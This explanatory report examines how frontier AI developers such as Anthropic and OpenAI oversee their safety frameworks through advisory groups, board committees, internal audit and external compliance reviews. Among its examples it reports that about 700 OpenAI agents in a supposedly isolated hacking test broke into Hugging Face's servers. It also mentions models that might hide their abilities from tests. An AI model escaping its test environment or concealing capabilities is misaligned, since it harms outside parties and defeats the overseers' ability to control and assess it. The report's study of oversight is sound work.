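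Some of the remaining commitments are easy to keep. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to either maintain it or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Staff could switch off a safeguard for a month without breaking the policy, as long as the company disclosed it afterwards. Anthropic does say it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Its plans for future safety work are "public goals", and it grades its own progress on them. GovAI observes that both the plans and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

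The definition of a threshold can matter as much as the safeguards attached to it. Anthropic has twice revised its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research since February. Under the July wording, the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement but has found this difficult to define.

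That explanation is plausible, and the board must approve such changes. But crossing the threshold can also require Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report, so the executives who propose the definition have some influence over when that requirement takes effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can limit this influence by asking for a review at any time, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026.

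Anthropic handled a doubtful case more cautiously in February 2026. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it would have had to make such a case only if the model had crossed the threshold. If the same people define a threshold and judge whether a model has crossed it, treating close calls as crossings reduces the harm that a biased judgement can do.

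### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. With the head of the safety organisation, it oversees the design and implementation of the Preparedness Framework and the company's adherence to it. The group also approves threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework.

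The group can only make recommendations, so it has much less power than this list suggests. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision and can act without waiting for the group. The company's leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms, so a chief executive who disliked the group's advice could replace most of the members within a year without dismissing anyone.

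Stelling and colleagues criticized frameworks for often leaving it unclear who has the final say. OpenAI's document makes this clear, so anyone reviewing a bad launch would know whose decision it was. Because the group only advises, it also avoids some of the conflict of interest that comes with a veto. But its members advise on whether the safeguards are good enough, so if they later checked compliance, they would partly be reviewing their own advice.

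OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. A separate verifier could use these records to see what the group knew before a launch and whether leadership followed its advice. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations, with limits on highly sensitive information.

The framework gives much less detail on breaches. Any employee can report a possible violation under a general company policy for raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But the framework does not specify who receives these reports or how to handle complaints about the group itself, and it has nothing comparable to Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board.

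The two companies also differ in how they handle arguments about competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Its framework doesn't require the board's approval, whereas Anthropic's does when a case relies heavily on marginal risk.

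### Two frameworks at OpenAI

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under California's Senate Bill 53 and the public summary of the framework the company must have under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI's Legal department runs the process for updating the document, decides which updates are necessary, and decides what a yearly assessment should take into account. OpenAI also promises ongoing "legal and compliance reviews" of whether the staff who manage risk follow the document.

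Having the legal department check compliance puts more distance between the checkers and the people who build models, since lawyers don't train models or run evaluations. It does little to separate setting the rules from checking compliance, because the same department may be deeply involved in both. Lawyers also have a duty to protect the company. A lawyer who found that forty engineers had used a model early would have to consider what the company would be admitting by writing it down.

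Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the company's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. The campaign points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the new framework, while several of OpenAI's stronger promises appear only in the old one. In the campaign's view, this casts doubt on how committed OpenAI is to those promises.

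OpenAI (2026), by contrast, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. On this account, the newer document only explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

The critics' best example of a missing promise is the one to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document says only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. Their complaint about outside testing is weaker. The newer document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, but the older promise applied only when OpenAI judged such testing necessary and a suitable tester was available.

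A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to promise less in the document that carries the fines. Having two documents also complicates verification, because a reviewer could report that OpenAI complied fully with its Frontier Governance Framework, and a reader who didn't know about the other document might think this covered the promise to halt development.

### The Astra decision

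OpenAI's promise about critical capabilities faced a test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. For cybersecurity, "critical" includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

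The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for a model like this. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It also said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and then classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, but it still had not updated the framework. The safeguards it described included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights and additional monitoring. The critics accept that OpenAI recognised the problem but object that it was improvising safeguards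 it should have settled beforehand.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what "specified" means. If the company had to write the safeguards into the framework, it carried on before meeting the condition. If it only had to choose them internally and put them in place, it may have complied. The sentence about updating the framework first doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to do so. Both readings are reasonable, and a choice between them would have been more convincing if made by someone with no stake in Astra's release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would advise on such a question and the chief executive would decide it.

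OpenAI could use the promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework to name an interpreter and a verifier as well as new safeguards. The rewrite also has to account for staff changes. Press reports in August 2026 described the end of the Preparedness team. Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed its head of preparedness and its head of safety systems among those who could propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving. OpenAI can reassign these duties, but a verifier would want to know who took over each one and when.

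### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The strongest check on OpenAI's leadership comes from an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business until October 2025, when the company reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept some powers over it. The attorneys general allowed the reorganisation in return for a list of commitments. Under these commitments, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues and must disregard the financial interests of shareholders.

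The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees the corporation's safety practices and can require it to reduce risks, even by halting a model's release. OpenAI's own framework already let the board reverse decisions, but the company can rewrite that framework more easily than it can withdraw from these commitments, which it made to two attorneys general.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. In other cases, its requests for more information had the same effect. He also said that OpenAI had not resisted. His testimony is better evidence of oversight than anything in the Preparedness Framework, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

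The critics doubt that the committee has enough independent capacity. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, and its members serve part-time. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the corporation's, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second. The two new directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

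A committee without its own staff depends on the company for most of what it knows. This dependence matters in incidents like the one in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were supposed to be taking part in an isolated test of their hacking ability.

OpenAI had some warning before the attack. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The company took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

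It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. If nobody did, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the harm happened during testing and the people running the tests decided on their own to continue. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. That is better than leaving it to the evaluation team, but the committee was also responsible for overseeing safety practices before the attack. A thorough investigation would have to establish what the committee knew and whether it should have asked for more information.

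Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and has an interest in showing that it weakened oversight, but its tally is more cautious than its rhetoric. Of twenty commitments to the attorneys general, it rated OpenAI as compliant on five and "potentially noncompliant" on three. On eight others it could only presume compliance, usually because it saw no sign of a breach. One of these eight is the committee's contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety. OpenAI hasn't published the terms of that right.

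### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Other large developers also leave most of these functions to their own executives. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. The same council periodically reviews how the company is implementing the framework, so it may be reviewing plans it approved.

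Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month leaves the release decision to a group of senior leaders, who can also ask for more testing or stronger safeguards. xAI said in its 2025 framework that it intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. Naming an owner makes clear who is accountable if a safeguard fails, but someone else still has to check the owner's work.

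Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves final deployment decisions to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Microsoft also places the framework under its ordinary corporate controls, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors have no part in launching a model and are used to reporting bad news to directors, but most have never had to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound.

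## Internal audit at an AI developer

Internal audit is a team inside a company that examines the company's risk management and reports its findings to the board. It is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Because internal auditors don't build products, write safety rules or decide on launches, an AI developer could ask them to verify compliance with its safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers mostly sought outside assurance on narrow technical matters, such as a model's capabilities or the security of their computers. It found little evidence of outside assurance on compliance with safety frameworks.

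### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, promotes the Three Lines Model. The first line does the company's work and manages the risks that come with it. The second line advises and monitors the first and challenges its decisions. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the other two and reports to the board.

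Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes who would belong to each line at an AI company. Researchers and product teams make up the first line, under an executive such as the chief scientific officer. They look for dangers in their models, build safeguards and protect the model weights. The second line typically includes risk managers and lawyers, who draft policies, train staff and track figures such as the number of incidents.

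Under the hypothetical rule about internal use, the training team would measure the model's cyber capability and keep colleagues from using the model until its safeguards passed the test. A safety or compliance team would write the rule, explain what "internal use" means and review the access logs every month. Internal auditors would check whether the training team had prevented early access, and whether the safety team's monthly review would have detected any.

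The safety team in this example both writes the rule and monitors compliance with it, which the Three Lines Model allows. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes the second line as establishing standards and then monitoring compliance. So a developer could follow the model and still leave policy-setting and routine compliance checks with one team. Internal auditors provide the separation by checking that team along with everyone else.

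A team's place in the scheme depends on its work, not its name. Schuett puts lawyers in the second line if they only give advice, but in the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. OpenAI's legal department, which decides what updates the company's Frontier Governance Framework needs and also reviews compliance, seems to belong to both lines. Many safety teams do too, because they both build safeguards and advise on them.

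The IIA revised its Three Lines Model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the basic structure and covers independence and coordination in more detail. According to a critique summarised in GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the revision drops clear examples of second-line functions, which makes it harder to place teams that both operate and advise. A developer would probably have to decide for itself where its safety team belongs by listing the team's tasks.

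### Why the safety team can't also be the auditor

Suppose one of the forty engineers had asked the safety team, before any of them opened the model, whether research counted as internal use, and the safety team had said no. An auditor who later found the nine days of early access would mainly have to decide whether that advice was right. If the safety team did the audit, it would be judging its own advice. It would also be judging its own choice of test if the auditor had to decide whether fifty requests for malicious code were a good one.

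The safety team also relies on engineers coming to it with questions, and engineers may ask fewer if an honest question can lead to an audit finding.

The rule against mixing these roles has exceptions. ICAEW accepts that internal auditors may advise on standards with the right safeguards. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) allow the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, to take on second-line duties if the company protects the auditors' independence. A small developer may have nobody else who can do the work, in which case it could ask an outsider to audit anything the chief audit executive helped to design.

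Moving staff between teams creates a similar problem. A safety engineer who joins internal audit brings badly needed knowledge, but she may soon have to audit a safeguard she built. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before such an engineer audits her own past work.

### Reporting lines and dismissal

A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. They report to the board's audit committee on matters of substance, such as what to audit and what the auditors found, and to a senior executive, often the chief executive, on administrative matters, such as expenses and office space. The audit committee consists mainly of directors who don't work for the company full-time. Having two reporting lines gives the auditors the practical support they need without letting management choose what they examine.

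A good test of whether this arrangement is real is who can appoint and dismiss the chief audit executive. The IIA's professional standards expect the board to authorise both decisions, although the chief executive can suggest candidates and give an opinion. If the chief executive could dismiss the chief audit executive without the board's approval, the auditor would have reason to avoid unwelcome audits even if nobody forbade them. Pay can have the same effect if the auditor's bonus depends on launching models on schedule.

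Formal protection does not guarantee internal auditors' independence. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that staying independent is a constant struggle. Directors may also depend on management's account of the chief auditor's performance.

When the arrangement works as Schuett describes it, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. For example, the risk officer might report that a model falls well short of a dangerous threshold, while the audit executive reports that the tests were too weak to support that claim.

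### One audit from start to finish

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary AI developer. Its auditors first read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, then draw up a register of risks rated by likelihood and impact. The risk that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack scores 15, tied for the highest rating in the sample, and is rising.

Next, the auditors trace how such an attack could happen and where the company could prevent or contain it. They list each point as a possible subject for an audit: tests of the model's cyber capability, classifiers that block harmful outputs, monitoring after release, incident response, and the launch decision.

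The chief audit executive turns this list into a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The sample plan gives 100 days each to the cyber tests and the classifiers, and 80 days to incident response, which the company has never tested.

In the incident-response audit, the auditors assess whether the company can contain confirmed misuse and repair the damage. They collect the response team's procedures, incident logs and the results of practice exercises. They also interview team members and examine the technical means of cutting off access or returning to an earlier version of the model.

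The auditors then test whether the procedures would work if staff followed them, and whether they work in practice. For the second test, the auditors might choose several past incidents and try to reconstruct what the user asked and how the model replied.

In the example, the auditors find that the logs don't keep enough of each conversation to investigate incidents. The company had deleted important data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated. The auditors rate the finding as medium because the missing data make it harder to find the cause of an incident and prevent another. Nobody had broken a rule, so the auditors catch the problem only because they assess whether the deletion schedule is adequate, not just whether the company followed it.

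The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, such as 90 days. Management replies with a plan, subject to legal review, and assigns it a deadline and an owner in the information security team. The auditors leave that team to make the change, and they report the finding and management's response to the board.

The audit ends only when the auditors have evidence that the company has fixed the problem. For example, they might check that a conversation the system flagged two months earlier is still stored. If management rejects the recommendation, the auditors can ask the board whether it will accept the risk.

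A plan like this concentrates on risks that the company already considers serious. In the sample register, misuse of an unreleased model by the company's own staff scores 8, the lowest rating, and has no date for a last assessment. The numbers are invented, but a real developer with similar ratings might not examine its internal access logs for a year or two, and so might never learn about the forty engineers. The auditors also get some of the information behind the ratings from the company's risk managers. They could guard against both problems by auditing a few randomly chosen low-rated areas each year.

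### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that some weak safety practices will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them. His main example is model testing. A developer might never test for a particular danger, or a model might behave differently in the laboratory than with real users. The people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, so they have reason to play down worrying results. Most tests show what a model does but not why, so a model that could hide its abilities might pass.

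Internal auditors could compare the developer's tests with those of other companies, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether people follow the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. An auditor with little technical training could spot a missing test by comparing two lists, but it would take a skilled researcher to work out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

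Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors would be independent of the research lead, and the engineer could talk to them without taking sensitive information outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors. At Anthropic, though, it would give an engineer who distrusts the Responsible Scaling Officer someone to report to besides another executive.

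One drawback of internal audit is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that redoing the work could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such delays can benefit the company too, noting that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That comparison is weak because investors were reacting to a visible error, and they might never learn about a skipped safety test.

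Few people know both AI and auditing, and internal auditors have traditionally focused on finance. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. He also expects that the first developer to set up an internal audit team would get most of the good publicity. This gives developers an incentive to set up a team that looks impressive but finds little. Schuett notes a similar worry that being seen to undergo an external audit can matter more than the audit's substance.

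Research from other industries offers only modest support for internal audit. Schuett describes a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The managers of audited units may simply have felt reassured. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but detecting payments to fake suppliers is very different from detecting dangerous capabilities in an AI model.

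Schuett found only one earlier study that mentioned internal audit at developers of highly general AI, a broad survey of expert opinion that he had led. Such a survey can show that experts like the idea, but not that internal audit works.

### What to audit, and who should do it

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit: the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. For the invented rule, auditors at the model level would test whether the fifty requests reveal how dangerous the model is. At the system level, they would check whether the access controls kept people out. At the governance level, they would examine who could grant an exception and whether the board heard about it.

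Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid for longest because reporting lines rarely change. But they can be misleading. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had written policies and lists of its risks but had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software. Model-level audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits can show whether the company would notice somebody defeating its safeguards, but not how often people succeed.

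A developer with little money might audit only its governance. In the case of the forty engineers, such an audit would probably have found no problems, because the rule, the officer in charge and the board's approval were all in place. Adding even a small check of the access logs would have been more useful than studying the organisation chart for longer.

The developer can hire its own auditors, contract the work out, or keep a small internal team that brings in specialists. Its own auditors get to know its systems and can examine sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may suspect them of being too lenient with their employer. A contractor can start quickly and has experience with other companies, but the developer has to share more secrets with it, and it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer advice or software.

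Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. This lets the company restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors, though someone has to decide who owns each finding and who follows it up. The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo contracted out its internal audit at first, then used a mix of its own staff and outsiders, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

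### How often to audit

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. AI developers change faster than that. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. An auditor who approved the tests for the first would know little about the tests for the third.

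Auditing everything every quarter would take up much of the safety team's time, since each audit involves interviews, document requests and follow-up. Formal audits this frequent are rare even in high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. If a problem arises suddenly, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

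Updating the audit plan costs much less than doing more audits, because it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have needed revising before the end of the year.

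Software can also check some safeguards continuously. A simple program could compare every use of an unreleased model with the date its safeguards passed, and flag the forty engineers on their first day. People would still have to decide whether the engineers' work counted as research, and check that the program was working.

### What auditors may see

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need for their work. At an AI developer, this could include model weights that a thief could use to cause great harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore use Homewood and colleagues' four types of information and suggest a different form of access for each.

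| Type of information | Examples | What auditors can't do without it | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Plan audits properly or establish who is accountable | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documents, testing methods | Judge whether procedures would achieve what the policy promises | Ordinary access, with a confidentiality agreement |
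| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Find out whether staff follow the procedures | Controlled access, with supervision for messages |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results | Check the model, or say much about the systems around it | An isolated workspace, with limits on time and use |

The isolated workspace, or "clean room", has no outside network connection and no way to copy data out. The company logs everything the auditors do there. Staff who audit only policies and governance don't need to enter it. A developer can also limit how long someone has access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

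Auditors who can't see enough evidence should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" that an audit normally aims for, and explain what they couldn't check. In the case of the forty engineers, an auditor without the access logs might still learn of the early use from an interview. If nobody mentioned it, the auditor should report finding no evidence of a breach but also not having seen the records most likely to show one, and directors would need to take both points into account.

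### Criticism from banking

The Three Lines Model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banking regulators began recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

The model has serious critics in banking. Schuett reports four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015. Staff who take risks often earn more by making profits than by being careful. The risk and compliance teams that monitor these staff can work so closely with them that they pick up the same attitudes. Those teams often lack the expertise to challenge the risk-takers, and the internal auditors may lack it too. Other critics say that several layers of checking create a false sense of security. Compliance teams may also not realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them.

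Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line to the model, made up of regulators and external auditors working closely with internal audit. Schuett replies that the criticisms deserve attention but don't discredit the whole model, which its supporters have improved over the years. He cites the argument that extra lines would make the model too complicated. He adds that when internal auditors intervene too late or side with management, this reflects how the company set up the function and whom it hired, not a flaw in internal audit itself.

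This reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on how a company applied it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He sees weak evidence against it in past scandals at companies that used it, and weak evidence for it in its continuing popularity.

He concludes that AI companies should ask how to apply the model well. The banking criticisms suggest that a developer could start by checking whether its research leads' bonuses depend on launch dates, whether its safety team can open the access logs without asking the training team for them, and whether any of its internal auditors has ever evaluated an AI model.

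### Insulating safety bodies from the chief executive

The banking critics' complaint about compliance teams that are too close to the business also applies to safety bodies at AI developers. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that OpenAI's chief executive controlled who sat on the Safety Advisory Group, while the board relied on that group for the information it needed to challenge him. If the group decided that a risk was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing.

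Caputo proposed borrowing protections from independent agencies in the US government, such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can't remove them without cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on government securities. This gives a president who wants a booming economy before an election less power over the Fed.

At OpenAI, members of the Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team would have similar protection against removal. The board would have to ratify their appointments. A separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work, so that they could oppose the chief executive without risking their jobs.

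These changes would slow some decisions and cost money. Caputo acknowledged that US courts had been turning against independent agencies, partly because they limit the executive's ability to act. But he argued that the case for insulation is stronger inside an AI developer, because a president and an agency are both meant to serve the public, while a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. He still considered outside regulation necessary.

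OpenAI's history shows how much the plan depends on the board. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and new directors replaced most of the board. A safety group protected by the old directors would then have depended on the new ones to keep protecting it. Even if individual members were protected, a company could still close their whole team, as press reports say happened to the Preparedness team in 2026.

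Caputo's proposal would make it easier for safety staff to give unwelcome advice, but it would not address self-review. A developer that could protect only one post would probably do better to protect the chief audit executive, who has no earlier safety advice to defend.

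## External reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

A chief audit executive who is hard to remove still works for the developer, so customers, regulators and competitors have limited reason to rely on her findings. They may trust an outsider more. But "audit" can refer to at least three kinds of outside examination, and a company that does well in one may do badly in another.

The most familiar kind of external review is a test of the model. In the invented example, an outside evaluator could send the model the fifty requests for malicious code, try harder ones, and find out how dangerous it is and how easily people could get round its safeguards. If the evaluator finds nothing alarming, the model may be harmless, or the evaluator may have lacked the time or skill to elicit its dangerous capabilities. No test of the model could reveal that forty engineers had been using it for nine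 days beforehand.

A compliance review could reveal the early use, because the reviewer compares what the company did with what its framework requires. However, the reviewer takes the rule as given, so the review cannot establish whether the rule is adequate.

An audit of the company's safety practices as a whole would cover the model, the rules and the people. The auditors might find that the fifty requests were a poor test, and that nobody had replaced them because managers' bonuses depended on the launch date. This kind of audit can establish the most, but it takes the longest and needs the most access. It also relies heavily on the auditors' judgement, since the industry has few agreed standards.

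METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards auditing whole companies. It assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment looked at how the companies used their agents, not just at a single model, but it covered only one kind of risk over one month.

### Benefits and drawbacks of compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues argue in detail for third-party compliance reviews. They prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process, a higher level of assurance and often a legal obligation. When their paper appeared in May 2025, Anthropic and the AI company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

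External reviews may improve compliance as well as measure it. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. An engineer who regretted opening the model early might find it easier to admit this to an outside reviewer than to the officer who oversees the relevant rule.

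Reviews also inform outsiders, including the company's competitors. This matters because some developers' promises depend on what their competitors do. For example, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall level of risk reduction for its most capable models, but only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. Companies rarely have such evidence about each other. A published compliance review would provide some of it, although a competitor could fully comply with a weak framework.

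The drawbacks include security risks, cost and error. Reviewers may learn where a company's defences are weak, and thieves could target the reviewers' own computers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though "third parties" covers far more than reviewers. A developer can reduce the security risks by limiting access much as it would for internal auditors, and by giving each reviewer only part of the material.

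The cost of a review burdens small developers most, because some of the work, such as negotiating terms, is the same however narrow the review. An inaccurate review could damage a compliant company's reputation or create a false sense of security.

Employees may also stop putting their doubts in writing if they expect an outside reviewer to read their messages. That would leave future investigators with less evidence. Investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident, for example, learned what NASA's engineers had feared partly from internal e-mails.

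### How to design a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages of choices.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with an organisation that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with experts in each subject |
| **Evidence** | Organisation charts, published policies and similar documents | Also written procedures and staff interviews | Also incident records, system logs and other technical evidence |
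| **Yardstick** | The framework as written | A short list of specific safeguards to check | A full list of specific safeguards to check |
| **Publication** | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | The summary, with detailed results for selected outsiders |
| **After a breach** | Nothing has to wait | Certain steps wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain steps wait until the company complies in key areas |
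| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation makes sense, because accountants know how to check a company's records for compliance with a rule, but few could judge whether a test for cyber capability was any good. Homewood and colleagues also consider consulting firms, law firms, and companies that specialise in auditing AI or computer security.

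The minimalist package might be worse than no review. An accounting firm would compare the organisation chart with the framework's loose wording, without interviewing anyone. The company would then announce that a famous firm had reviewed it, without revealing the result. The firm would almost certainly miss the forty engineers. An interviewee might mention them in the more ambitious version, but only the comprehensive version includes the access logs.

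Even the comprehensive package doesn't require a company to comply in every area before it can proceed. This seems sensible, since otherwise a minor breach, such as an engineer opening a model an hour early on a disconnected machine, could delay a release. The yearly schedule for regular reviews is harder to defend. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews prompted by an event, such as a major release, but at the release rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, at least three major models could come out between one regular review and the next.

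### Turning a vague promise into testable criteria

A reviewer can assess compliance against the safety framework's own wording or first translate it into more precise criteria. These criteria can be a control framework, which is a list of specific safeguards that the reviewer checks one by one. They can also be a process framework, in which the reviewer grades how mature each process is, for example whether staff improvise it each time or follow a tested routine.

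One clause in Anthropic's policy shows why translation is necessary. Anthropic plans to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These classifiers are AI systems that screen conversations with a model and block help with tasks such as making biological weapons. The clause doesn't specify how to measure robustness or which conversations the classifiers must screen, and the policy allows exemptions for trusted users. A reviewer might break the clause down as follows (the criteria are invented).

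| Criterion | Evidence | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers screen every request from anyone without an exemption | A list of all the ways to reach the model, and a comparison of the requests it received with those the classifiers screened | Unscreened requests that no exemption explains |
| A named person approved each exemption for a stated purpose and period | The list of exemptions and a random sample of exempt accounts | An account with no approval, or an expired one |
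| The current classifiers stop at least as many attacks as the original ones did | Both versions, run against the same old and new attacks | A worse result, beyond a margin agreed in advance |
| Staff find out within a day if the classifiers stop working | Alarm records and a planned switch-off in a safe test system | Nobody notices the switch-off |

The reviewer can check three of these criteria mostly by looking things up. Comparing the classifiers takes more judgement, because the result depends on which attacks the reviewer chooses. By choosing them, the reviewer partly decides what "robust" means, which is policy-setting. The reviewer can limit this problem by agreeing on the criteria with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer before collecting evidence, and by publishing them with the result.

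The first criterion could have caught a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report and that The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that supplied them had weak screening. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

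A reviewer who sampled the classifiers' logs would have found nothing wrong, because the contractors' conversations weren't in them. Comparing the total number of requests with the number screened would have shown that some hadn't been screened. Anthropic later had one of its models search the old transcripts. Staff then read the 62 high-risk conversations that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

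Whether this was a breach depends partly on what counts as internal use, as in the invented example. A 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy had allowed the company to protect models in internal use with access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that contractors were internal users, but it would then have had to explain how it was monitoring conversations it wasn't logging.

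### *Frontier AI Auditing* and its assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose going beyond compliance reviews to what they call frontier AI auditing. Third parties would rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information.

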